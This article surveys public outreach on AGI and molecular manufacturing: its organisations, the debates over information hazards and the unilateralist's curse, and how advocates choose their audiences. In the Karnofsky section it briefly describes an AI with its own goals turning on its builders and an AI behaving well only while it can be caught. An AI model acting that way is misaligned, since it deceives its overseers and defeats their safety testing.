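# Public outreach on transformative technologies: AGI and molecular manufacturing

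## Who does this outreach, and what they want from it

Public outreach on transformative technologies is the effort to inform or persuade people outside a technical field about inventions that do not yet fully exist but could change almost everything. Organised outreach began in 1986, when the engineer K. Eric Drexler published a popular book on molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building things molecule by molecule. From 2000 onwards, other groups took up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some of these groups want to speed up a technology, and others want governments to ban it.

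### The technologies in December 2026

Chemists normally work on molecules in bulk, mixing substances and letting them react. In molecular manufacturing, nanoscale machines would place molecules exactly. A machine would bring a reactive fragment of a few atoms to a chosen point on the workpiece, let it bond there, and repeat the step until the product was complete. Drexler first imagined swarms of microscopic "assemblers", some of which could copy themselves. This led to the grey goo scenario, in which self-copying nanomachines consume the living world. He later dropped the swarms. In its history of the idea, the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, describes the revised design as a "nanofactory" no bigger than a microwave oven that would turn pure chemicals into finished goods.

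Living cells show that molecular machines can build complicated things, but nobody has built a nanofactory. Even *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), a generally hopeful survey, describes it as a long-term goal. So far, laboratories can fold DNA into programmed shapes, make simple molecular machines and move single atoms. Two results from 2026 come closer to the original proposal. *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Posch, 2026) describes carbon structures that researchers formed by mechanical positioning with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip can move individual atoms. *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (AZoNano, 2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee developed an AI system that manipulates single molecules to build custom materials. In *Revolution in a Box* (Cascio,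 2006), Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, two advocates of molecular manufacturing, gave a caution that still applies to the microscope work. They said that moving atoms with a microscope far larger than the atoms is no way to manufacture on a large scale.

(The word nanotechnology, in its broad sense, covers any work on structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, most of it ordinary chemistry and materials science, and advocates have fought over the word for decades.)

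It is hard to say whether AGI has already arrived. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Researchers have never agreed on a test. Astra's results are still strong. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from step to step. Within days of these statements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra then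 formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote on September 10. The computer scientist Toby Walsh remained unconvinced, saying in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Many speakers now use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, but Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the terms measure different things. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Superintelligence does not exist yet, but some experts think it may come as soon as next year, as Croxton (2026) reported in November in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

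Most of the fear about these technologies concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count as the second kind, even if everyone survived it.

### Why it is an odd thing to campaign about

Drexler had no molecular machines to show people, whereas an anti-smoking campaigner can point to a cancer ward. He therefore developed "exploratory engineering", the design of things that known physical law permits but that present tools cannot make. He used computer models of molecular gears because the gears themselves could not be built.

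The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the most advanced AI work, argued in its 2024 communications strategy that no demonstration can show the capabilities it fears most, because "by the time they can, it will be too late". It left demonstrations of weaker, precursor abilities to others. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but listeners must take the decisive step on reasoning alone, which is hard. Outreach on AI looks easier than outreach on molecular manufacturing because anyone can open a chatbot, but people's experience of one may be of a helpful assistant that drafts letters, which gives them little reason to fear more advanced AI.

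A listener can't settle the matter by asking an expert either. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027, while LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gave a median date of 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the two and finds that part of the gap may come from how AGI is defined. Benaich offers no definition, whereas LEAP's is demanding and requires AI to outperform experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the human cost. Recent experience favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over the past 18 months superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. That is a good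 reason not to dismiss an advocate's timeline as hype, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence would kill anyone.

Experts have disagreed on a more basic question about molecular manufacturing, which is whether it can work at all. Foresight argues that physical law determines what engineers can eventually build, so one can be confident that the technology is possible without firm knowledge of when or how it would be developed, or what it would cost. For a sceptical chemist, whether it can work depends entirely on how it would be developed.

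The groups doing this outreach also describe very large stakes. Foresight predicts cheap access to space, the end of nearly all disease, and a choice about whether to age. Treder and Phoenix thought that the owner of one nanofactory could have thousands more within a day, and could use them to track six billion people or to build weapons far stronger than the world's combined conventional forces. MIRI expects misaligned superintelligence, meaning systems whose goals conflict with human survival, to kill everyone, but it also holds that never building smarter-than-human machines would be a tragedy. Claims this large sound like salesmanship or science fiction, even when the person making them has done the calculations. Drexler recognised this problem early and used the term "mental immune systems" for habits that help people tell credible extrapolations from fantasies.

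### The organisations

According to *California Dreamin'*, historian McCray's study of Californian technological enthusiasm, Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986) for nonspecialists. That year he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to develop the book's ideas, secure the benefits and prevent the dangers. Artificial intelligence was part of the plan from the start because Drexler expected machines to design things once other machines could build them. Peterson is now Foresight's interim president, and the institute describes its work as advancing science and technology for the benefit of life through grants, prizes, events and fellowships.

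Foresight opened a blog in May 2000 with a post announcing Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on how to code a general intelligence that could rewrite itself. That year, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to work towards a benevolent superintelligence. The institute took the name MIRI in 2013 and, after several changes of strategy, now seeks a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development.

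Treder and Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002 and worked unpaid. They took a position between giving up on managing the technology ("resignation") and giving up the technology itself ("relinquishment"). They wanted molecular manufacturing developed as fast as it safely could be, because they thought the realistic alternative was that somebody else would develop it irresponsibly. By 2006 they had recruited a task force of more than 60 experts to work out policy.

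The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, along with others, founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale catastrophe. AI has become its main concern.

The newer groups run ordinary political campaigns. ControlAI's public appeal, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence anywhere, and defines it by power instead of intellect, as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. The Seismic Foundation's founder, Sander Volten, came from advertising, where he worked at the creative agency 180. In Women's Forum's *Sander Volten*, he describes the foundation's method as using media to build awareness, understanding, urgency and action. Populer's company profile, *Seismic Foundation*, lists 2025 as its founding year and a staff of at most ten. Groups in this field are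 typically small, and ControlAI's work with Canadian lawmakers began with one person.

### What they want

Foresight looked for recruits before it tried to reach the public. For recruiting and raising money, a few hundred of the right readers are more useful than a million casual ones. Drexler and Peterson drew first on the space settlement movement, where both had been active in the L5 Society, and then on Silicon Valley's programmers. The space entrepreneur Jim Bennett, who helped them, told McCray that they did not want an organisation as "mass-movement oriented" as L5. The same people also provided money. John Walker, whose company Autodesk sold design software, became a supporter after reading *Engines* and seeing a future market in software for designing molecules. Mitch Kapor, a founder of Lotus, was another early donor, and programmers who had made money from a stock-market flotation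 would give a few thousand dollars each.

To win acceptance from scientists, Foresight held an invitation-only research conference in 1989, Drexler published the technical book *Nanosystems* in 1992, and from 1993 Foresight awarded Feynman Prizes to working scientists, one of whom, Fraser Stoddart, later shared a Nobel Prize. But this aim began to conflict with attracting public support. McCray finds that Drexler's publicity, together with his lack of laboratory research, made him controversial among scientists, and the planners of the US government's nanotechnology programme largely ignored him. Foresight concedes that the grey goo passages in *Engines of Creation*, the book that had brought in supporters and donations, put off many scientists, who did not want to be blamed for a danger they considered impossible.

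People who want a law need the support of legislators, and usually of voters too. MIRI says that lawmakers will water down any bill unless they truly understand the danger. ControlAI first informs the public, then helps people write to their representatives, and then briefs the representatives. Such campaigns can now cite bills in the United States and the United Kingdom, which Perrigo (2026) reported on in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Food & Water Watch already has a petition supporting it, *Congress*.

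Nearly every group says it wants an informed public, but this aim is the hardest to define. Drexler took it seriously enough to propose "fact forums", in which impartial but knowledgeable juries would establish the scientific facts before anyone argued about policy. For most campaigners, though, public knowledge is a means to something else. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a listener who understands the whole argument but rejects it counts as a success, as they would for a teacher but not for someone campaigning for a ban.

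### From reach to action

Whatever the aim of outreach, five links describe how far it has got with people: reach, understanding, concern, salience and action. Salience, the least familiar, is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think of it. The Seismic Foundation reported that in its 2025 survey of over 10,000 people, those who wanted more regulation of AI outnumbered those content with current rules by three to one, but someone who wants more regulation may still vote entirely on the price of housing.

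To see how the chain can break, suppose a group makes a short film about superintelligence and two million people watch it. To measure the film's effect, the group also sends it to 1,000 people picked at random, all of whom watch it, and withholds it from another 1,000. A month later, the group surveys all 2,000 people.

| Link | What the group counts | Saw the film | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
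| Reach | Watched the film | 1,000 | 0 |
| Understanding | Can say what superintelligence is and why some researchers fear it | 610 | 240 |
| Concern | Think the danger serious | 520 | 390 |
| Salience | Name AI among their three most important issues | 31 | 30 |
| Action | Have written to a legislator | 4 | 4 |

The group could truthfully tell its donors that the film reached two million people and that a third more viewers than non-viewers thought the danger serious. But the film has not brought a law any closer. A clearer script would not help, because viewers understood it and then went back to worrying about rent and hospitals. If the group had only wanted to inform the public, the film would count as a great success.

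Real campaigns can seldom fill in the right-hand column. The head of ControlAI's Canadian work, who writes as Ishual, has personally briefed over 135 of Canada's roughly 430 parliamentarians since July 2025, and more than 40 parliamentarians publicly support the group's statement (Ishual 2026, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*). Reaching almost a third of a national legislature in under a year and a half is remarkable for one person. A public signature is also an action, and most outreach never counts actions. But it is unknown how many of the 40 would have signed without a briefing, and none of them has yet had to choose between the statement and something else their voters want.

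## Deciding whether to publicise an idea, and which technology to put first

Before a group makes a film or briefs a legislator, it has to decide whether spreading its idea will do more good than harm. Most campaigners never face this question, but it arises when a group warns about a technology that could kill everyone, because the audience may include people who would like to build it.

### The case for silence

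In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Some ideas are hazardous even without technical detail. A capable physicist who has the idea of a fission bomb may be able to work out the rest, and she would learn that the effort can succeed if she saw somebody else's bomb explode. Bostrom also counted progress as a hazard when it gives people powers they may misuse, and his examples included molecular nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

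Outreach groups are most likely to create an attention hazard, which is harm done by drawing attention to a dangerous idea, even one that is already public. Bostrom explained that someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. If the people defending against him keep talking about viruses, he may conclude that viruses are a better bet than explosives. The more accurately they identify their worst weaknesses, the less he has to search. So campaigners can't justify a vivid warning just by pointing out that the facts are already online.

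That attacker is imaginary, and real cases are less tidy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the case of the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb. By then he believed that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

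Molecular manufacturing is a milder case. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines both threatened life on Earth. MIT Technology Review later described Zyvex, a start-up that had grown up around his ideas and intended to build his assembler. Zyvex shows that a writer who publicises a technology can't limit the readership to people who will be careful with it. The book also promised enormous benefits, so the company's existence doesn't prove that the warning attracted builders.

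### The case for speaking

Advocates of publicity usually claim both that other people will find the idea anyway and that an early warning gives everyone time to prepare. Rotblat had assumed that physicists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and he was right. In *The Plan to Singularity*, his strategy for creating a smarter-than-human intelligence, Yudkowsky (1999) similarly wrote of his own idea that "if we don't spread it, someone else will", and called this the "But someone will" rule. He inferred that hostile accounts were bound to appear and that advocates should try to present a favourable one first.

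Trying to suppress an idea can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. This is an argument against bans, but a scientist who writes about something else runs little risk of drawing attention to the idea, because nobody notices that a paper was never published.

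Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard was to ignore it, because the benefits of information are so large. He also quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders defend secrecy partly because their power comes from access to secrets. He worried that if scholars allowed themselves convenient exceptions to truthfulness, the habit of truthfulness would weaken. He left open whether a general policy of caution or openness was better.

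The argument for publicising a dangerous idea because "someone else will" depends on how likely that is, and Yudkowsky offered only "the feeling" that it was true. An example with invented figures shows that the probability may have to be high. Suppose the idea carries a 10% risk of disaster if it emerges unannounced, because nobody has prepared. If an advocate publicises it now, people prepare and the risk falls to 8%. If it never emerges, the risk is zero. Publicising it then reduces the risk only if the chance that it would otherwise emerge unannounced is above 80%.

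| Chance that the idea emerges if the advocate stays silent | Risk of disaster with silence | Risk of disaster with publicity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 8% |
| 90% | 9% | 8% |
| 80% | 8% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 8% |

Publicity is better only if the chance that someone else will find the idea is above 80%, which is the 8% risk with preparation divided by the 10% risk without it. An advocate who thinks someone else will *probably* find the idea should therefore still keep quiet. The less preparation reduces the risk, the higher this threshold is. If preparation cut the risk only to 9.5%, the chance of discovery would have to be above 95%, and if it achieved nothing, there would be no reason to speak even if discovery were certain. The example leaves out the value of delay, which favours silence, and the benefits of the technology, which may favour speech.

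### What Drexler decided

Drexler first published on molecular manufacturing in 1981, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. When he described the paper to Eisenhart (1992), in *Nanotechnology Separating Myth From Reality*, he gave it a purely technical purpose. Many scientists thought nobody could design a protein from scratch, because a long, floppy molecule can fold in so many ways. He set out to show that it was feasible, and that protein machines could build successively better machines until engineers had full molecular manufacturing. He did not mention weighing the dangers of publishing these ideas.

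A more dramatic account comes from a commenter on one of Yudkowsky's essays, who wrote in 2008 that Drexler had been so worried about misuse that he put off writing up his ideas. According to the commenter, Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* only when he saw several fields heading towards nanotechnology without any realistic criticism. About eleven years later another reader asked for a citation, and nobody replied. The story may be true, but without a source it is hearsay, and Drexler's motives in 1981 can't be documented beyond the technical aim he described.

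His motives in 1986 are clearer, though the explanation comes from an article he wrote eighteen years later, when he was defending his reputation. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) recalled fearing that the public would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the downsides, so he sketched a worst case in the book. He wrote for the public because he regarded the technology as inevitable and wanted society to examine it beforehand. This reasoning combines "someone else will" with the value of early warning. In 2004 he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks. He regretted the catchy name "grey goo" and the image of swarming machines, but not the decision to publish.

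By 1992, however, Drexler was worried about the opposite mistake. He told Eisenhart that the nightmare was no longer a world that plunged ahead blindly, but one in which people dwelt on the destructive uses until governments classified the technology as military, began a rivalry over it and ended up at war. Bostrom named this kind of risk an attention hazard nineteen years later. Drexler said that the people most concerned with these issues had settled on admitting the dangers while giving more weight to medicine, wealth and a cleaner environment. He could hardly have withdrawn the subject by 1992, because Japan's trade ministry had announced $185 million for nanotechnology research in 1991.

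### When several people could publish

Rotblat and Drexler each made the decision alone, though others might have decided differently. Bostrom and his co-authors showed that this creates a problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse, even if everyone involved is sensible and well-meaning.

Suppose that five groups know an idea that would do harm if published, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. (These figures are invented too.) The idea stays secret only if all five groups judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or about 59%. So there is a 41% chance that at least one group publishes. With twenty groups, the chance would be 88%. In general, if *N* groups each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

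The same thing happens at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that all the other participants may think the winner paid too much. Bostrom and colleagues based their fuller model on this similarity. In the model, each person estimates the value of an action, with a random error that follows a bell curve, and acts if the estimate is above zero. When the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a lone person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

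Bostrom and his co-authors include *The Progressive*, an American magazine, among their historical cases. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. The magazine's staff believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and his co-authors thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether that was a mistake. Their example of a clear mistake is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other landowners could have done the same but had not.

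The curse also makes the argument that "someone else will publish it anyway" less persuasive than it seems to the person making it. If one of the five groups stays silent, the chance that at least one of the other four publishes by mistake is only 34%, far below the 80% that the earlier example required. It would take sixteen other groups to push the chance above 80%. An outsider might also discover the idea independently. But if each group publishes because it expects the others to, their expectations come true only because they all acted on them.

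The 41% figure assumes that the groups' errors are independent, but groups that share members, donors and reading tend to make the same mistakes. If all five relied on the same analysis, they would all be wrong 10% of the time and all be right otherwise. Small advocacy movements probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Consulting one another helps them less than it would if their errors were independent, because the groups they consult may share the same error.

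As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a principle of conformity: people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group acts no more often than it should. These people could begin by sharing their evidence, although sharing it may be the act in dispute. They could also raise their own standards without talking to anyone. In one version of the model, a person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two people in this position, and above 1 if there are four. Or they could accept a majority vote, real or imagined, while keeping their own opinion, which Bostrom and his co-authors summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed after a conference at Asilomar produced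 guidelines in February 1975.

The authors consider the objection that progress often depends on people who ignore their peers. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with his security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. The authors answer that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who failed, and that a vote including outsiders might have gone Ellsberg's way. They also suggest that scholars in the past were too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. Now that scientists win prizes for being first, the authors think this correction may no longer be necessary.

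*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and observes that the curse tends to be brought up by people who want to stop somebody else from acting. The observation has some merit, but Bostrom and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to anyone who can block a joint effort single-handedly, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. If every group had to consent before any could speak, the most timid would decide for all of them. A majority vote avoids both problems, but it raises the question of who should vote. Those able to publish are easy to identify, but an idea that could end the world affects everyone else as well.

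### Nanotechnology or AI first

An advocate who decides to speak must still choose which technology to focus on. Drexler discussed assemblers and thinking machines together in 1986. Yudkowsky later argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that the order in which they arrived could determine whether humanity survived.

Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, chiefly through war. He believed the best protection would be a mind greater than any human's, with enough power to prevent catastrophe. The best way to get one, he thought, was to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could repeatedly redesign itself, using its improved intelligence each time. He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, which he presented as a probable deadline for beating nanotechnology, not as a forecast. He based the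 rest of the plan, including whom to tell, on the need to build AI before nanotechnology arrived.

A simple calculation supports developing AI first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of extinction and AI a 10% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. If AI comes first and then makes nanotechnology safe, the total risk is only 10%. Making AI more dangerous in the example doesn't change which order is safer, because humanity has to face AI sooner or later either way. But if rushing to build AI first raised its risk to 40%, that would exceed the 28% risk of letting nanotechnology come first. The argument also fails if the AI doesn't make nanotechnology safe. It fails too if nanotechnology isn't coming soon, and nobody has built a nanofactory sixteen years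 after Yudkowsky's deadline.

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) described the plan as a mistake and explained how he came to make it. He grew up believing that people who worried about technology were usually wrong. In 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow enthusiasts argue that defence against nanotechnology would be easy, perhaps with impenetrable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that engineers could not even secure computer networks where they controlled every bit. During that argument he first noticed that the survival of intelligent life was at stake.

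Yudkowsky kept his existing plan to build AI as fast as possible, but gave it a new justification, that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. In 2008 he regarded this as a failure to rethink conclusions he had reached when he saw no such danger. His example is a warning that arguments for putting one technology first tend to favour the one the speaker already likes. Lara Foster, a reader of the essay, also questioned the premise. She thought a nanotechnology accident would more likely kill several thousand people and lead to regulation, whereas a self-improving AI might seem benign until it was too late to stop. Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI, eventually went much further and began campaigning for a shutdown.

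Foresight also moved towards AI, but more gradually and for more practical reasons. In *Christine Peterson on the ’80s futurist movement* (Wiblin, 2017), Peterson says that she and her friends first backed space settlement as an answer to overpopulation and scarce resources. They turned to nanotechnology because it might ease the same problems more cheaply, since settling space had immense up-front costs while nanotechnology grew out of chemistry, "a small science". According to Wiblin's summary, further analysis later suggested that nanotechnology was not such a large risk, and people from that circle turned to biotechnology and AI.

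In 2017 Peterson said Foresight was "ramping up" its work on AI. Forecasts had shortened, and she was hearing of a non-trivial chance of AGI in under ten years, mainly because companies were investing so much money and talent. She expected companies to deliver the benefits without help, and governments to notice the dangers far too late. That year Foresight brought together almost all the organisations working on the future of AI for a workshop, because they did not talk to each other enough. It held more AGI workshops in 2018 and 2019, on coordination between great powers and between companies. When many other groups took up AI governance, Foresight shifted its workshops to the overlap between AI safety and computer security.

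Its rule was to compare how much attention a problem already received with how much its own community could add. That is why most of its fellowships, prizes and workshops still went to molecular nanotechnology in 2023. Yudkowsky had asked which technology was most dangerous, and a group that asks which is most neglected can easily reach a different answer.

Neglect isn't a sufficient reason to promote something, though. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review of molecular manufacturing by the charity evaluator GiveWell, found that few organisations worked explicitly on the technology. But GiveWell was highly uncertain whether the benefits of speeding it up would outweigh the risks. It also doubted how much policy research could achieve while experts disagreed about whether the technology was feasible.

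### Which ideas about AI to spread

By 2023 nobody could keep the idea of AGI secret, but advocates could still choose which parts of it to amplify. To show how that choice can go wrong, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, imagined in an essay that year someone trying to convince a friend that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes, and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The friend won't care about the danger unless he believes in the power, so the speaker starts with the power, which is also much easier to understand. The friend takes in only that part, decides that people or countries he likes should get there first, and sets out to help build powerful AI as fast as possible.

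In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has chosen a competition frame over a caution frame, a frame being the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. People who see AI as a competition focus on who will build it and often want to speed up their own side, while people who see it as a matter for caution worry that a race will ruin everyone and want to slow down and cooperate. Karnofsky saw some truth in both views but expected the competition frame to win by default, especially among national security officials, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries.

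He therefore advised against telling people only that powerful AI is important and may come soon. He had similar doubts about saying that AI is dangerous without explaining how, since "dangerous" also implies "powerful". A listener with a vague idea of the danger may also relax too early, when engineers fix a visible fault but not the deeper problem.

He most wanted people to hear that an AI with goals of its own could turn on whoever built it. If that is true, being the first to build one is no protection. He also wanted the public to understand that an AI might behave well only while people could catch it misbehaving, so reassuring test results could mislead. For that reason, he thought developers should have to demonstrate that a system was safe before releasing it. He also hoped people would admire research on controlling AI and accept that companies might have to act against their commercial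 interests.

Karnofsky wrote that he had seen the friend's story happen in several significant cases but shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check how common it is. He disagreed with the charge that warnings had done more harm than good by attracting investment to AI. His advice rests on experience and reasoning, and he did not compare audiences who had heard different messages. The essay is also hard to follow. One reader complained that it referred to five or ten others for its main concepts, and Karnofsky agreed that it took a lot of background to understand. If readers of a specialist forum struggle with the full argument, a mass audience may well remember only that AI is powerful.

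## Choosing between scientists, decision-makers and the public

Once a group has chosen an idea to spread, it has to decide who should hear it first. It can try to persuade specialists in the nearest field, people with money or power, or the public directly.

Specialists are hard to impress, but everyone else asks them whether an idea makes sense. To persuade them, an advocate needs something they can check, such as an experiment, a design or a well-posed problem. Decision-makers rarely check anything themselves. They need someone they trust to vouch for the idea, and a request they have the power to grant. The public can supply votes, small donations and recruits if people can grasp the point quickly and act on it.

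Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), by Luke Muehlhauser, found that movements have succeeded with each of these audiences. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was starting to fund research on the risks of advanced AI, and Muehlhauser looked for young fields that had once been in a similar position. He read or skimmed published histories, but looked fairly thoroughly only at bioethics, and warned that his impressions of the other fields were more likely to be wrong.

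The founders of bioethics bypassed the medical specialists. From the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on, so theologians and philosophers took them up full-time. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, they turned to these outsiders, which annoyed many doctors. Muehlhauser estimated that $10–20 million from philanthropists and other early funders had helped to transform medical ethics. But doctors had left the subject almost empty, which chemists have never done with chemistry.

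The economist Friedrich Hayek and his allies spent decades cultivating elites (academics, think-tank analysts and journalists), so that free-market ideas were ready when the economic troubles of the 1970s discredited the alternatives. In American law, Henry Manne ran economics seminars for judges, and 40% of federal judges had attended one by 1990. Muehlhauser doubted that every movement could copy Hayek, because big business stood to gain from free-market policies and paid to promote them.

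Animal advocates and environmentalists depended much more on ordinary people and small donations. Ruth Harrison's exposé of factory farming, *Animal Machines* (1964), caused an outcry in Britain that led to an official commission. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues asked about 40 leaders in animal welfare what had first drawn them in, and more than half named Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* (1975). So a popular book can start a movement, but Singer's readers could visit a farm to see what he was describing, and could immediately change what they ate.

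### Two fields that courted the public early

Muehlhauser's examples of failure were molecular nanotechnology (his term for molecular manufacturing) and cryonics, the freezing of people medicine can no longer save so that future doctors might revive them. Both fields had grown unusually slowly. Only about 250 people had been frozen since the 1960s.

He noticed that advocates in both fields had written for a popular audience before doing much technical work. The press coverage irritated scientists in neighboring fields, chemists in one case and cryobiologists (who study life at low temperatures) in the other. Those scientists thought their own work deserved the coverage more, and some wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates also spoke dismissively of the sciences from which they could most easily have recruited, and the scientists then excluded the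 advocates.

Cryonics is the better documented of the two. It began with a popular book, Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes the people who took up his idea as scattered amateurs and lone researchers. Mike Darwin's *Cold War* (1991) is a long account of what followed. Darwin, a cryonicist himself, warned readers that one of the "generals" was writing the history.

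According to Darwin, relations between cryobiologists and cryonicists started well. In 1968 the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, later one of the fiercest critics of cryonics, gave friendly advice by telephone on how to freeze a patient. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, accepted cryonicists' funding for his research on rat hearts and wrote a column for their newsletter. But by about 1970, colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory board to resign. In 1982 the members of the Society for Cryobiology voted overwhelmingly for by-laws that allowed its governors to refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead "in anticipation of their reanimation". The blogger ciphergoth (2010), in *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics*, could find the text of the rule only on the website of Alcor, a cryonics company. The society dropped the rule in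 December 2017. The next year it accepted that people may do as they wish with their bodies, but called cryonics "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

An episode from 1985 shows how damaging the exclusion was. Cryonicists presented research at the society's annual meeting on cooling dogs and replacing their blood. Although the research was not about cryonics, the society's board voted ten to none, with one abstention, not to publish the abstracts, on the grounds that publication would harm the society. Critics often tell advocates of a speculative technology to do proper science. By 1985 that advice was no use to the cryonicists, because the people best placed to judge their science had stopped judging it on its merits.

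### Whether publicity was to blame

Muehlhauser was very uncertain that any of this had slowed either field. He acknowledged that the doubtful feasibility of the central claims might be the whole explanation. For example, a cryobiologist might avoid cryonics because they think freezing damages a brain beyond repair, even if they don't resent the press coverage.

Darwin's chronology also fits the theory only in part. He thought that envy of media attention played a role, but he wrote that until the mid-1970s cryonicists had criticised cryobiologists only mildly and never personally. By then, sympathetic scientists had been under pressure for years. If he was right, the disparagement can't have started the hostility, though he was not a neutral witness on that point. He also suggested two causes unrelated to publicity. One was the cryonicists' lack of money. Several cryobiologists had been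 willing to take their funding, but in 1974 the cryonicists had to turn down a research proposal they couldn't afford. The other was moral objection. Harold Meryman, a leading cryobiologist, wrote in 1978 that he found the goal of freezing humans "deeply disturbing", and better evidence would not have reassured him.

Molecular manufacturing and cryonics are not quite separate pieces of evidence. In 2006 Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed reasons why molecular manufacturing had met such resistance, and Fight Aging!'s *Learning From the Slow Acceptance of Molecular Manufacturing* reprinted the list. The reasons included Drexler's "unforgivable sin" of writing a popular book, the grey goo scenario, a shortage of experimental evidence, and the fact that Drexler and other nanotechnology advocates had spoken in favour of cryonics. Some scientists may therefore have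 scorned molecular manufacturing because of its association with cryonics.

Fight Aging!, which campaigns for longer healthy lives, blamed the trouble on the word "nanotechnology" rather than on anything Drexler did. Once governments were offering large sums for nanotechnology, it argued, researchers with more modest aims attacked anyone whose use of the word might endanger their funding. The timing gives this theory some support, since Drexler's book came out in 1986 but his public debate with the chemist Richard Smalley did not take place until the early 2000s, when the money was arriving.

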